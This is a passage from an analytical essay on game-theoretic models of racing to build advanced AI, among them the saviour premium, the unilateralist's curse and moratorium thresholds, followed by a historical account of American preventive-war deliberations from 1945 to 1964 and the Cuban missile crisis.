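D appears again, but now it favours deployment. Tan calls the last term the "saviour premium". Suppose a state gives itself a 0.6 chance of success and its rival 0.5. With D at 100, the premium is 10, ten times the cost of deployment, and the threshold for V falls to (1 − 10)/0.6, or −15, so the state would deploy even for no prize. It would accept a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe because it expects a 50 per cent chance if its rival deploys instead.

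This requires very little confidence. The premium exceeds the cost of deployment once π_self is more than I/D above π_rival, which here is one percentage point. The premium also grows with D, so a state that takes the catastrophe more seriously has more reason to hurry. Tan sees the same reasoning in public statements by the heads of several AI companies.

The harm from a mistaken belief depends on which part of it is wrong. If there is no prize and the rival would have deployed with a 0.5 chance of success, a state whose own chance was also 0.5 gets −51 by deploying instead of −50 by waiting, losing only the 1 point deducted for deploying. If its true chance was 0.4, it gets −61 and has raised everyone's risk of catastrophe from 50 to 60 per cent. But if the rival would have held back, waiting would have given the state 0, so even a state that was right about its own safety loses 41 by deploying.

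With these numbers, misjudging the rival's intentions can do more harm than misjudging safety. If there is no prize and the state is right about both chances of success, deploying is better only if the rival is more than 82 per cent (41/50) likely to deploy. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) cites Albert Einstein's later remark that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

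Two states can also hold this belief about each other. If each rates the safety of its own system at 0.6 and the other's at 0.5, both will deploy as soon as they can, though at most one can be right that its system is safer. Rushing also leaves them less time for safety research.

### The most optimistic party decides

Even parties with no rivalry between them can act too soon. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine several parties who all want what is best for everyone. Any of them can take a step that affects the rest, and each judges independently whether the step would do good. If the step is in fact harmful, and each party has a chance p of wrongly approving it, the chance that at least one of N parties goes ahead is

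1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

With five parties and a 20 per cent chance of error each, the chance that at least one errs is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent. With ten parties it is 89 per cent. Nobody in the example is selfish or unusually careless, but the most optimistic judgement determines the outcome, and it is usually too optimistic. The winner's curse in auctions is similar, because the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth.

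Tan presents the saviour premium as a formal version of this curse, but the two have different causes. Bostrom and colleagues assume that the step has the same value whoever takes it, while a state feels the saviour premium only because it thinks the value depends on who does. The two effects can add up, since the state that overrates its own safety may also fear that a less careful rival will take the step first.

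The 67 per cent figure depends on the errors being independent. AI developers read the same research and may use similar tests, so they could easily make the same mistakes. If all five parties always erred together, the chance of a mistaken deployment would be only 20 per cent, but none of them would object when it happened. The true figure for a given group probably lies between the two.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which a party in this position should become less willing to act alone, by enough to offset the curse. It can do this by pooling information, discounting its own estimate, or leaving the decision to the group. In their worked example, the true value of the step and each party's error both have a standard deviation of 1. A lone party should act whenever its estimate is above 0, while each of two parties should require at least 0.54, and each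 of four at least 1. Requiring a majority vote among the five parties with a 20 per cent error rate would cut the chance of a mistaken deployment from 67 per cent to about 6 per cent, if their errors were independent.

The principle is harder to apply to rival states, since a government that expects the winner to dominate it has another reason to ignore the vote. The curse also works in reverse when a plan needs everyone's consent. If a pause fails when any state leaves it, its survival depends on the state that thinks least of it.

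Bostrom and colleagues consider a historical objection to their own argument. Some people who acted against the judgement of their peers did a lot of good, such as Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. They reply that other biases, such as deference to authority, may have made independent action too rare in the past, so that the curse happened to offset them. This seems fair, but such an offset offers little reassurance where a single mistake could be irreversible.

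### How much safety a racer gives up

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that choose how careful to be, whereas Tan's states choose only whether to deploy. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e stands for enmity. When μ is large, differences in capability affect who wins more than reductions in safety do.

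Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se. But the team would have won anyway in one case out of n, and there the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. These effects balance when

s = μ/(en),

or at full safety if that expression is above 1. The paper's formulas give the following chances of disaster when μ is 2.

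| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Enmity always adds to the danger, and extra teams usually do. Surprisingly, more information can too. Two bitter enemies take every precaution when they know nothing about either team's position, but run a 42 per cent risk of disaster once they can see each other's. With full information, the leading team's safety level is its lead over the runner-up divided by the level of enmity, e, so closer races are more dangerous.

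In this model a disaster is never worse than defeat by a bitter enemy, since both are worth 0. If a disaster is worth −D instead, winning rather than losing is still worth se, because D cancels as it does for Tan. But a team that cuts corners also makes its own victory more likely to end in disaster, which now loses it 1 + D instead of 1. Safety becomes μ(1 + D)/(en). For five bitter enemies, it rises from 0.4 when D is 0 to full safety when D is 1.5. The same factor of 1 + D applies with full information, where only very close races stay dangerous if D is large. The prospect of a large catastrophe therefore restrains racers who can choose how carefully to proceed, even if it doesn't persuade them to leave the race.

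The finding about information is less robust. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins, and Emery-Xu and colleagues replace this with a contest between two states in which luck also counts. A state that leads by k in net performance wins with probability

1/(1 + e^(−mk)),

where e is the usual mathematical constant and m measures how "decisive" the race is. (This means how reliably better performance wins, which is separate from how much power the winner gets.) A lead of 0.5 gives a 62 per cent chance of winning when m is 1 and 99 per cent when m is 10. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut safety drastically. On balance, making capabilities public is riskier than keeping them private only in highly decisive races. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be more decisive when the new technology is a further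 step along a known path, because resources then turn into results more predictably.

Tan reaches a related conclusion about monitoring. If inspectors show that a rival is years away, the leader can take its time. But if they report that the rival is nearly ready, the state that is behind may deploy an unsafe system to avoid losing.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that learn over time and can wait until they understand a technology better. A state that is far behind tends to give up, and so does a closer one if it could tolerate losing. A laggard is dangerous when it is hostile and fairly capable, because it has a real chance of winning but only if it takes risks. In that case, the shared risk falls if the laggard catches up.

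Their model also shows that making a technology safer can increase the total risk, because states may then use versions they would otherwise have left alone. Suppose, using Tan's payoffs, that the prize is worth 50 and the rival will not deploy. At π = 0.5 the state needs a prize of 102, so it waits and there is no risk. If research raises π to 0.8, the prize needed falls to about 26. The state deploys, and its rival, which gets none of the prize, now faces a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe. Stafford and colleagues find that beyond a certain level of safety, further improvements reduce the total risk.

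### When holding back is the better choice

Whether restraint is rational depends largely on what it would change. In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries that each choose to develop AI at a baseline pace or accelerate. The country that finishes first gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. If only one accelerates, the slower country finishes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared harm c.

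Take A = 100, B = 0 and x = 0.3. If the rival accelerates, accelerating is worth 50 − c and holding back is worth 30 − c, so c cancels and the country should accelerate. If the rival holds back, accelerating is worth 70 − c and holding back is worth 50. Here c counts. When c is below 20, accelerating is better whatever the rival does, and the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma: each does what is best for itself, and both end up worse off than if they had held back. When c is above 20, mutual restraint is an equilibrium too. The general dividing line is

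(0.5 − x)(A − B) = c.

A larger shared harm, c, also lets a country hold back with less trust in its rival. If c is 30, a country should hold back only if it thinks its rival is at least two-thirds likely to do the same, but if c is 200, a 10 per cent chance is enough. In the earlier game with a disarming technology, by contrast, a 4 per cent chance of attack was enough to make striking first the better choice.

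Abraham and colleagues also let the race run over many rounds. The technology might arrive in any of them, so progress before it arrives also matters. Suppose c is 10, which would make a single round a prisoner's dilemma. If the technology has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, restraint can still hold, provided the slower pace earns about 1.1 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50 per cent, the slower pace has to earn 10 more. Restraint therefore gets harder as the technology gets closer. It is also harder if moving faster earns more in the meantime, as it may for companies selling each new model. With a 10 per cent chance of arrival, if accelerating alone earned 1 more per round, c would have to exceed 29 instead of 20 for restraint to hold. The model favours restraint in one respect, because it assumes that development at the baseline pace carries none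 of the shared cost.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that what makes the race seem worth winning also makes it too dangerous to run. A system that could defeat any army could also defeat the state that built it, if that state lost control. They assume that states want security more than domination, and conclude that each would prefer mutual restraint and would race only if it expected the other to. They call this a trust dilemma. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a mutual race is worth 1. If only one state races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0, so restraint is the better choice unless the rival is more than 89 per cent likely to race. (Their printed table gives the 2 to the state that holds back, which would contradict the text.)

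In these models, a state might also rationally choose to build the system. Suppose the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it doesn't. If a Chinese victory would be as bad as losing control, building is the better choice because it carries the lower risk. An agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese project below 10 per cent would make not building the better choice.

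A different view of defeat would also change the decision. Suppose losing control is three times as bad as a Chinese victory, and a Chinese system would have the same 10 per cent chance of escaping control. The expected loss is then 0.30 from building (0.1 × 3) and 0.24 from holding back (0.2 × (0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1)). A government that sees no difference between defeat and extinction will therefore take risks that a government expecting to survive defeat would refuse.

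Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, look for the point at which a moratorium serves a state's own interest. A state that races runs a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if it wins, a figure they base on expert surveys, and a state that pauses runs none. A safe victory is worth 1, a safe defeat is worth 1 − W, and a catastrophe costs C. A state should join a rival's pause if C is above

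(W/(1 − s))(1 − e^(−B))(1 − P) − 1,

where s is the safety of racing (0.85), P is the state's chance of winning when both make the same choice, and B measures how much racing speeds a state up. It should pause even against a racing rival if C is above

(sW/(1 − s))(e^B − 1)(1 − P) − 1.

The table applies these formulas to several cases.

| Case | Cost C above which to pause if the rival pauses | Cost C above which to pause even if the rival races |
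|---|---|---|
| Even race, winner takes all | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Same, with twice the uncertainty about who wins | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Even race, a safe loser still gets 0.3 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Leader with an 88% chance, winner takes all | any cost | 1.4 |
| Laggard in that race | 3.6 | 16.4 |

In the first case, a state should pause whatever its rival does if it considers a catastrophe more than about nine times as bad as a safe victory is good. If that ratio is between 1.6 and 8.9, it should pause only if it trusts its rival to pause too. When one state has a clear lead, the leader pauses and the laggard races if the ratio is between 1.4 and 3.6. Stafford and colleagues find much the same danger in capable laggards.

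Unlike D in Tan's model, C does not cancel when the rival races, because a state that pauses in this model can still win. In the first case, it has an 18 per cent chance of beating a racing rival, and the world then gets a safe system. If pausing meant giving up all chance of winning, the second threshold would be infinite, and no catastrophe would be large enough to justify pausing unilaterally. The "moratorium" in the formulas is therefore closer to a slow and perfectly safe programme than to a halt, so the case for careful development looks stronger than the case for stopping unilaterally.

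Roussel and colleagues point to open letters, opinion polls and government summits since 2023 as signs that people now take the cost of losing control more seriously. That is only indirect evidence about the beliefs of the governments that would have to pause.

If the payoffs favour racing, governments could try to change them. Tan suggests making each state post a deposit that it loses if it deploys an unsafe system. In his example, a deposit of 100 would raise the threshold from 2 to 102, and one of 200 would raise it to the planner's 202. He admits that nobody could post twice the cost of global ruin, though smaller deposits would still help. His formula takes the deposit only if the system fails, but he also proposes taking it for any deployment without safety certification, in which case 100 would be enough to reach 202. Someone would also have to keep the money out of reach of a state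 about to become the world's most powerful.

Sharing the prize reduces the fear of losing more directly, but a modest share has little effect. If the loser gets a share S, the threshold for deploying is I/((1 − 2S)π). A 20 per cent share raises the threshold only from 2 to 3.3, and a 40 per cent share raises it to 10. Raising it to 202 would require giving the loser 49.5 per cent. A future winner may also break its promise to share, which is the commitment problem behind preventive war.

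An exchange made during the race would be easier to trust. *The IAEA Solution*, a paper named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes a pact in which the laggard gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The laggard doesn't have to wait for the winner to be generous, and it can resume work if the leader stops sharing.

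## The American nuclear lead from 1945 to 1961

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first, and it stayed far ahead for more than a decade afterward. American leaders knew that the Soviet Union would eventually be able to hit back. In the models of preventive war, a state in that position may have good reason to attack, and some Americans argued that the United States should. This is the closest historical test of those models, although American bombers were much slower and less thorough than a disarming technology would have to be.

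The table compares the official American stockpile figures released by the Department of Energy (1993) with estimates of the Soviet stockpile from *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, a list published by the Indian disarmament coalition CNDP.

| Year | American warheads | Soviet warheads |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0 |
| 1948 | 50 | 0 |
| 1949 | 170 | 1 |
| 1950 | 299 | 5 |
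| 1951 | 438 | 25 |
| 1952 | 841 | 50 |
| 1953 | 1,169 | 120 |
| 1954 | 1,703 | 150 |
| 1955 | 2,422 | 200 |
| 1956 | 3,692 | 426 |
| 1957 | 5,543 | 660 |
| 1958 | 7,345 | 869 |
| 1959 | 12,298 | 1,060 |
| 1960 | 18,638 | 1,605 |
| 1961 | 22,229 | 2,471 |

The Soviet column is rough. For 1948 the same list gives the United States 110 warheads, more than twice the official figure.

The United States needed aircraft to deliver its bombs, and in 1948 it had only about thirty bombers modified for the job. By mid-1950 it had more than 260, while Soviet bombers could reach America only on one-way flights. Missiles came late in the period. The Natural Resources Defense Council's *Table of US Nuclear Warheads* lists 6 strategic warheads on American missiles in 1959 and 144 in 1961, when bombers carried more than 6,700. Throughout the period, an American first strike would have depended on aircraft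 that took hours to arrive.

### What planners expected an attack to achieve

Until 1949 the Soviet Union had no nuclear force to disarm. American planners meant to use the atomic bomb as they had used ordinary bombs against Germany and Japan, to wreck the industries that supplied the enemy's army. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) follows this idea through a series of war plans. The earliest, Pincher, combined an atomic air offensive with preparations for a ground invasion, which planners hoped the bombing might make unnecessary.

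In 1949 a committee set up by the Joint Chiefs of Staff estimated that the Soviet Union would lose 30 to 40 per cent of its industry in an atomic attack on seventy of its cities, but that the bombing might unite the population behind the government. According to the historian David Holloway, the committee did not expect the attack to defeat the Soviet Union, and the Joint Chiefs built this assumption into their next emergency war plan.

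The Soviet army could also answer an atomic attack by occupying Western Europe. The National Security Council's *NSC 68*, a secret review of American strategy from April 1950, said that even destroying all the planned targets would probably not prevent this. Stalin had almost no atomic bombs, but his ability to retaliate against America's allies with conventional forces was in effect a second-strike capability.

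### Why two presidents rejected preventive war

Some of the advocates preferred an ultimatum to war. Between 1945 and 1948 the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that the West should use its monopoly to make the Soviet Union accept international control of atomic energy, threatening war if necessary. He thought Stalin would probably give way. But according to a 1957 obituary in *Life* magazine, the mathematician John von Neumann, a founder of game theory, said that if others proposed bombing the Russians tomorrow, he would ask why not today.

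Inside the armed forces, the case for preventive war rested on the advantage of striking first. General Orvil Anderson, who led the writing of a post-war survey of the bombing of Japan, wrote that an enemy building a force intended to destroy America commits an act of war, so destroying that force first is self-defence. By this reasoning, almost any arms race would justify an attack. When Anderson, by then commandant of the Air War College, recommended preventive war in a 1950 interview, the Air Force chief of staff removed him. In August of that year, the Secretary of the Navy, Francis Matthews, said publicly that the country should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace".

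Gentile shows that such ideas reached the president. In 1947 the board that evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini proposed redefining aggression so that American forces could act before an enemy did significant damage. The Joint Chiefs sent the report to Truman with the relevant paragraphs in brackets, noting that the choice was political. Some of what Gentile calls preventive war, including parts of this proposal, would strictly be called preemptive, because it assumed an enemy was already preparing to attack. Truman rejected the whole idea in his memoirs: "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." Gentile cautions that Truman wrote this after deterrence had become accepted doctrine, and that in the late 1940s American plans aimed to win a war.

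The reasons given at the time are therefore better evidence. The National Security Council conceded that striking first was becoming more valuable, but expected an attack to begin a long war that would ruin Western Europe. It also called a surprise attack "morally corrosive" for Americans, and expected many people in allied countries to doubt that the war was just, which would make it hard for the United States to build a satisfactory international order even if it won. The Council also ruled out the approach Russell had favoured, saying that the United States was not prepared to use its atomic superiority as a threat to extract agreements.

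It made an exception for a Soviet blow that was on its way or about to be delivered. It also gave a reason to worry about delay, predicting that by 1954 a Soviet surprise attack might do serious damage to vital American centres, and that two large atomic arsenals might then act as an "incitement to war". Schelling described the same reciprocal fear in a paper eight years later. The Council proposed to build up American and allied strength and hope that the Soviet system would change.

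Eisenhower came closer to supporting preventive war than his public statements suggested. In September 1953 he wrote to his secretary of state that if the arms race became unbearable, duty to future generations might require starting a war at the best moment. The next year a study group for the Joint Chiefs suggested considering whether to provoke a war before Soviet hydrogen bombs became a serious menace. Eisenhower turned this down, and a basic policy paper of January 1955, NSC 5501, rejected preventive war and acts intended to provoke war. He objected partly because of the aftermath, and asked senior officers what the civilised world would do with a ruined territory from the Elbe to Vladivostok. But he kept the option of a preemptive attack, which remained in American war plans.

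### The Berlin study of 1961

By the summer of 1961 the Soviet Union was threatening Western access to West Berlin. It had hundreds of bombers but, according to American intelligence, very few intercontinental missiles. The American war plan, SIOP-62, offered little except an enormous attack. With full warning, the United States would have launched about 2,300 aircraft and missiles carrying some 3,400 weapons. The National Security Archive's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) puts the expected deaths at 108 million Soviets and 104 million Chinese. The plan would have struck China even if China had stayed out of the war.

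*Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (Kaysen, 1961) proposed a smaller first strike. Carl Kaysen, an economist on the White House staff, doubted that a president would order SIOP-62 if the Soviet army defeated three Western divisions on the road to Berlin. He also thought the plan would fail to protect Americans, because an attack on that scale would give the Soviet Union warning and it would launch at least some of its weapons.

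Kaysen began with 88 aiming points: 46 home bases for Soviet bombers, 26 forward bases that the bombers would use on their way to America, and 16 points at missile sites. Strikes on the forward bases could wait an hour, which left 62 points for the first wave. Because 21 of these lay close to another target, some aircraft could hit two, so 41 bombers would be enough. He allowed for a quarter of the force to turn back or be lost, which raised the number to 55. They would spread out, cross the Soviet border at low altitude, where the defences were weakest, and drop all their bombs within fifteen minutes.

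He estimated that the first raid would kill fewer than a million Soviet citizens, perhaps little more than 500,000. The United States would hold back most of its force and tell Khrushchev that Soviet cities would be safe if he spared American ones.

The estimates for the American side were far less comforting. Kaysen wrote that anywhere from none to nearly all of the Soviet weapons could survive and hit their targets. He expected 5 to 13 million deaths even if only a few megatons fell on American cities, because a handful of large weapons could destroy New York and Chicago. He put the whole Soviet force at 1,000 to 2,000 megatons, so 1 per cent of it could do that much damage if it reached the cities.

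The plan also left no margin for error. If each of the 55 bombers had an independent 75 per cent chance of getting through, at least 41 would get through only about 60 per cent of the time, and they would have to be the right 41. Even a 99 per cent chance of destroying each aiming point would give only a 41 per cent chance of destroying all 88. Kaysen called for detailed studies and exercises before anyone relied on his figures.

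Kaysen's memo also described how a false alarm could turn into a war. If the Air Force launched its bombers on a mistaken warning, the first wave would take about six hours to reach the line where it needed a further order to proceed. If it was called back, it would need about eight hours on the ground after returning before it could fly again. Kaysen feared that leaders would hesitate to accept that an alarm was false, because recalling the bombers would leave the country weaker in the middle of a crisis.

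General Maxwell Taylor, the president's military adviser, gave Kennedy a summary on 19 September. Kennedy asked whether a limited first strike was feasible and whether an attack could spare cities, China and Eastern Europe (Burr, 2001, *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration*). The next day he met General Thomas Power, who commanded the bombers. Power doubted the low estimates of Soviet missiles, and advised striking first if nuclear war was inevitable and the key Soviet targets had been found. There is no record that Kennedy commented on this advice, but he did ask how quickly the Soviet Union could launch its missiles.

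Soviet missiles on routine standby might have needed up to three hours to launch, but fuelled missiles with alert crews needed only five to ten minutes. That was less than the time between the first and last bombs in Kaysen's plan, so some missiles could have been launched before the raid ended. Kaysen's instructions to the planners assumed that both sides' forces would already be on high alert. A crisis serious enough to make a first strike worth considering would therefore also have made the strike less likely to work.

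General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, defended SIOP-62 in October and tacitly rejected the alternative. He argued that more flexible plans would have to wait for forces that could survive an attack. Khrushchev dropped his deadline for a Berlin settlement that same month. In a 1986 interview for *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, Carl Kaysen said that he and his collaborator, Henry Rowen, had never urged anyone to put their plan in place.

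In July 1961, the American nuclear lead had not clearly peaked. The American Prospect (1994) describes a briefing that Kennedy received that month on plans for a preemptive strike, when the United States was pulling ahead in land-based missiles. A government that expects its lead to grow has a reason to wait. The argument for preventive war requires a lead that has already peaked, and leaders can only guess when that has happened.

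### Whether to bomb China's nuclear programme

China had no nuclear weapons in 1963 and could not strike American territory, so the United States had much less reason to fear retaliation. Kennedy was also more alarmed. One adviser recalled that Kennedy saw a Chinese test as likely to be the worst event of the decade. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) shows from declassified papers that his government explored sabotage, commando raids from Taiwan and air attacks.

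None of the options looked good. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs thought that using overt force without Soviet approval to bring China into a test ban was unrealistic because of the danger of escalation. Khrushchev showed no interest when an American envoy raised the subject that July. Kennedy doubted that aircraft could deliver 300 to 500 commandos deep into China without being shot down. In December the Joint Chiefs finished a plan for conventional bombing, but it needed so many flights that they suggested studying a nuclear attack instead.

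The State Department analyst Robert Johnson then questioned whether the danger justified attacking China's nuclear facilities. He expected a nuclear China to remain cautious, since American forces could devastate it and it could not do the same to the United States. Bombing might delay the program by four or five years, but China would probably then rebuild underground. China could also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases, and the United States might not know where all the facilities were. On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson accepted his advisers' view that it would be better to let China test a bomb than to attack unprovoked. The Soviet ambassador declined a last American approach ten days later, and China tested its bomb on 16 October.

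China's test showed that Robert Johnson had been right about the intelligence. American analysts had expected a plutonium bomb and had watched a suspected reactor at Baotou. China instead used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou, which Johnson had believed to be unfinished. An attack on Baotou alone would not have destroyed the plant that supplied the bomb's uranium.

Burr and Richelson think an attack on China's nuclear programme would undoubtedly have done far more harm than good. That seems likely, given how cautiously China behaved after it got the bomb. But President Johnson was campaigning as the peace candidate and trying to keep China out of the Vietnam War, so his decision not to attack doesn't show what he would have done with a low-risk, reliable way to stop the programme.

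### Which restraints would hold against a better weapon

A shortage of bombs and aircraft adequately explains why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union in 1947. But by 1955 the United States had over 2,400 warheads and the Soviet Union had perhaps 200, so Eisenhower had other reasons for restraint. A country with a decisive technology would not face that shortage either.

A threat like the one to Europe would still restrain a state whose technology disabled only nuclear weapons, because its rival could retaliate by invading an ally or by using biological weapons or sabotage. To escape this restraint, the attacker would have to stop armies as well as missiles, which is much harder than the phrase "disarming first strike" suggests.

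Better sensors would reduce the uncertainty about targets, and Kaysen hoped that last-minute intelligence would remove some of it. But an attacker cannot count the weapons it has failed to find. The mistake about Lanzhou, a large fixed plant, came after years of effort with spy planes and satellites. Uncertainty would probably still restrain an attacker, though less than before, and a leader who trusted the sensors too much might not feel restrained at all.

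The moral objection to a first strike looks the most likely to weaken as technology improves. Kaysen thought killing half the Soviet population was so disproportionate to a dispute over Berlin that he looked for an attack that would kill fewer people, and that attack was easier to contemplate. A technology that could disarm a rival with almost no deaths would make an attack easier still to contemplate. Some of the shame of an unprovoked attack would remain, as would the resentment of allies, but neither is likely to matter as much as a hundred million lives.

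Eisenhower's question about the aftermath would still matter if the technology could destroy a country but not govern it. A superintelligence that could also police and administer a defeated country might solve that problem, but the attacker would need to have this further ability or expect to have it soon. Robert Johnson thought the United States could live with a nuclear China. A state that believes this about its rival has little reason to attack, however easy an attack becomes. This belief is much harder to hold, though, if the rival's weapon would itself be decisive.

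### How often states attack first

In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter classed only three of the 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980 as preemptive: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950 and the Arab–Israeli war of 1967. He argued that such wars are rare partly because attacking first is politically damaging.

The figure is a share of wars, so it does not measure the chance that a frightened state will attack. If the three wars came out of ten crises in which both sides feared a first strike, the risk in each crisis was 30 per cent, but with a thousand such crises it was only 0.3 per cent. States also try to avoid these crises, for instance by protecting their forces, as Wohlstetter urged. Many of the most dangerous situations are therefore missing from the sample because governments prevented them, and a technology that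 arrived suddenly might not give them time to do so.

Reiter's count also excludes preventive wars, and a decisive technology would mainly create preventive motives. The line between preemptive and preventive war is hard to draw. *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a study for the US Defense Department, notes that scholars who insist on the distinction struggle to define it. Because Reiter counts only three preemptive wars, reclassifying a few wars would change his total considerably.

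*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), by Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, examines preventive action more directly. It covers the occasions between 1941 and 2000 when states attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear programmes of countries without nuclear weapons. States were more likely to do so when they had fought the other country before, when that country was highly autocratic, and when the two countries' foreign policies differed. States that felt threatened enough were willing to accept serious consequences. This suggests that the restraint shown towards China was not a general rule.

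Their targets, however, could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, so the study is a better guide to attacks on unfinished nuclear projects than on finished arsenals. It also depends on what governments have disclosed, and secretive states have probably considered many attacks that no data set includes. An official's account of Kennedy musing about an "anonymous airplane" that might destroy the Chinese facilities, for example, stayed classified from 1964 until 1994.

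The United States did not start a preventive war between 1945 and 1961, but this is weak statistical evidence that the risk was low. Even with a 17 per cent chance of starting one every year, it would have had about a one-in-twenty chance of avoiding one for the whole period. The years were also not independent trials, because three presidents made all the decisions, and they had much the same allies to consider and much the same fears about Europe.

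## The Cuban missile crisis compared with a disarming technology

In October 1962 Kennedy had to decide whether to attack Soviet missiles in Cuba before they were ready to fire. An American U-2 spy plane photographed their launch sites on 14 October. Kennedy saw the pictures two days later and debated in secret with his advisers until 22 October. He then announced a "quarantine", a naval blockade to stop offensive weapons from reaching the island, and said he would treat any nuclear missile fired from Cuba at a country in the Americas as a Soviet attack on the United States. The quarantine began on 24 October. Four days later Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles. In return, Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American Jupiter missiles from Turkey.

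The United States had an enormous nuclear advantage throughout the crisis. The table shows the forces at or near their peak, from Norris (2012), *The Cuban Missile Crisis*.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental missiles | 182 | 42 |
| Submarine missiles within range | 112 | 0 |
| Bombers able to reach the other country | 1,479 | 160 |
| Weapons able to reach the other country | about 3,500 | about 300 |

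Even these figures overstate Soviet strength. Norris thinks that American and Canadian air defences would probably have stopped the Soviet bombers, leaving only the 42 missiles. Six of those took twenty hours to prepare and ten took about three hours, but the 26 in silos could launch within five to fifteen minutes.

### What the missiles in Cuba added

Raymond Garthoff (1962), a State Department specialist on the Soviet bloc, assessed the Cuban missiles in a memorandum of 27 October. American intelligence then estimated that the Soviet Union had about 75 launchers for intercontinental missiles, well above Norris's later figure. Cuba had 24 launchers for medium-range missiles, and Soviet crews were building at least 12 more for missiles with twice the range. Together, the launchers in Cuba would increase the first salvo the Soviet Union could fire at the United States by over 40 per cent.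 About 40 per cent of American strategic bombers were on bases within range of the medium-range missiles, and the United States had no early-warning radar facing south.

Garthoff estimated that once the sites were finished, a surprise attack would leave the United States with about 15 per cent of its weapons, roughly 30 per cent fewer than if there were no missiles in Cuba, which implies that about 21 per cent would otherwise have survived. That would still leave more than 500 of its 3,500 weapons, and Garthoff's calculation assumed a degree of surprise that Soviet leaders could not count on. He thought it very unlikely that the change would tempt them into war. He was more worried that the Soviet Union, which had over 500 such missiles at home, could ship more of them to Cuba until they threatened the whole strategic balance.

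Kennedy's concern was partly political. According to the National Security Council (1962) minutes for 20 October, he said that the United States could live with Soviet bombers in Cuba, but that missiles there would have an entirely different effect on Latin American opinion. The Pentagon's *DOD/ISA draft paper, November 14* (State Department) lists a similar political aim first among plausible Soviet motives: to show the world that the United States was too indecisive or frightened to respond even where it was much stronger. The second motive listed is a better first strike against American nuclear forces and their command system.

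### What an air strike would have missed

General Taylor, by then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, argued for an immediate preventive attack. He told the Council on 20 October that this was the last chance to destroy the missiles, because Soviet troops would soon camouflage them too well for anyone to find. Kennedy agreed that the threat grew worse each day and expected some fifty missiles to be ready by mid-December.

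Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, replied that an air strike would destroy two-thirds of the missiles at best, and that Soviet crews could fire the others from any mobile launchers that survived. The next day, according to *Notes on Meeting with President Kennedy During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1962), published by Teaching American History, officials assumed that Cuba held about 48 missiles, of which they had found about 30. "The best we can offer you is to destroy 90% of the known missiles," Taylor said. That would have destroyed about 27 missiles and left about 21.

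The same "90 per cent" appears differently in another record of the meeting. McCone (1962), the director of the CIA, wrote in his *Memorandum of conversation among the President, Attorney General, Secretary of Defense* that an air strike could not be guaranteed to destroy all the missiles, and that the military "indicated a 90 per cent probability". If each of the 30 known missiles independently had a 90 per cent chance of being destroyed, the chance of destroying all of them would be about 4 per cent, not the 90 per cent that a reader of this memorandum alone might infer. The 18 missing missiles would also still be on the island.

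The CIA thought that between eight and twelve missiles were operational and could be fired on two and a half to four hours' notice, including a final countdown of 20 to 40 minutes. Soviet crews would have ten minutes' warning of the first wave of American aircraft and forty minutes' warning of the second, so a missile already close to launch might be fired before the second wave arrived. Kennedy considered warning Soviet personnel so that they could leave, but his military advisers feared that any warning would give crews time to move the missiles.

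The attack would also have been hard to keep small. University of Virginia Press' *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962* records that the Joint Chiefs agreed they would rather do nothing than attack only the medium-range missiles. Their plan of 20 October needed 800 flights. McNamara expected it to kill several thousand Russians, lead to an invasion of Cuba and provoke a very strong Soviet response. President Kennedy thought the Soviets might respond by blockading Berlin. Robert Kennedy, the attorney general, compared a surprise attack to Pearl Harbor.

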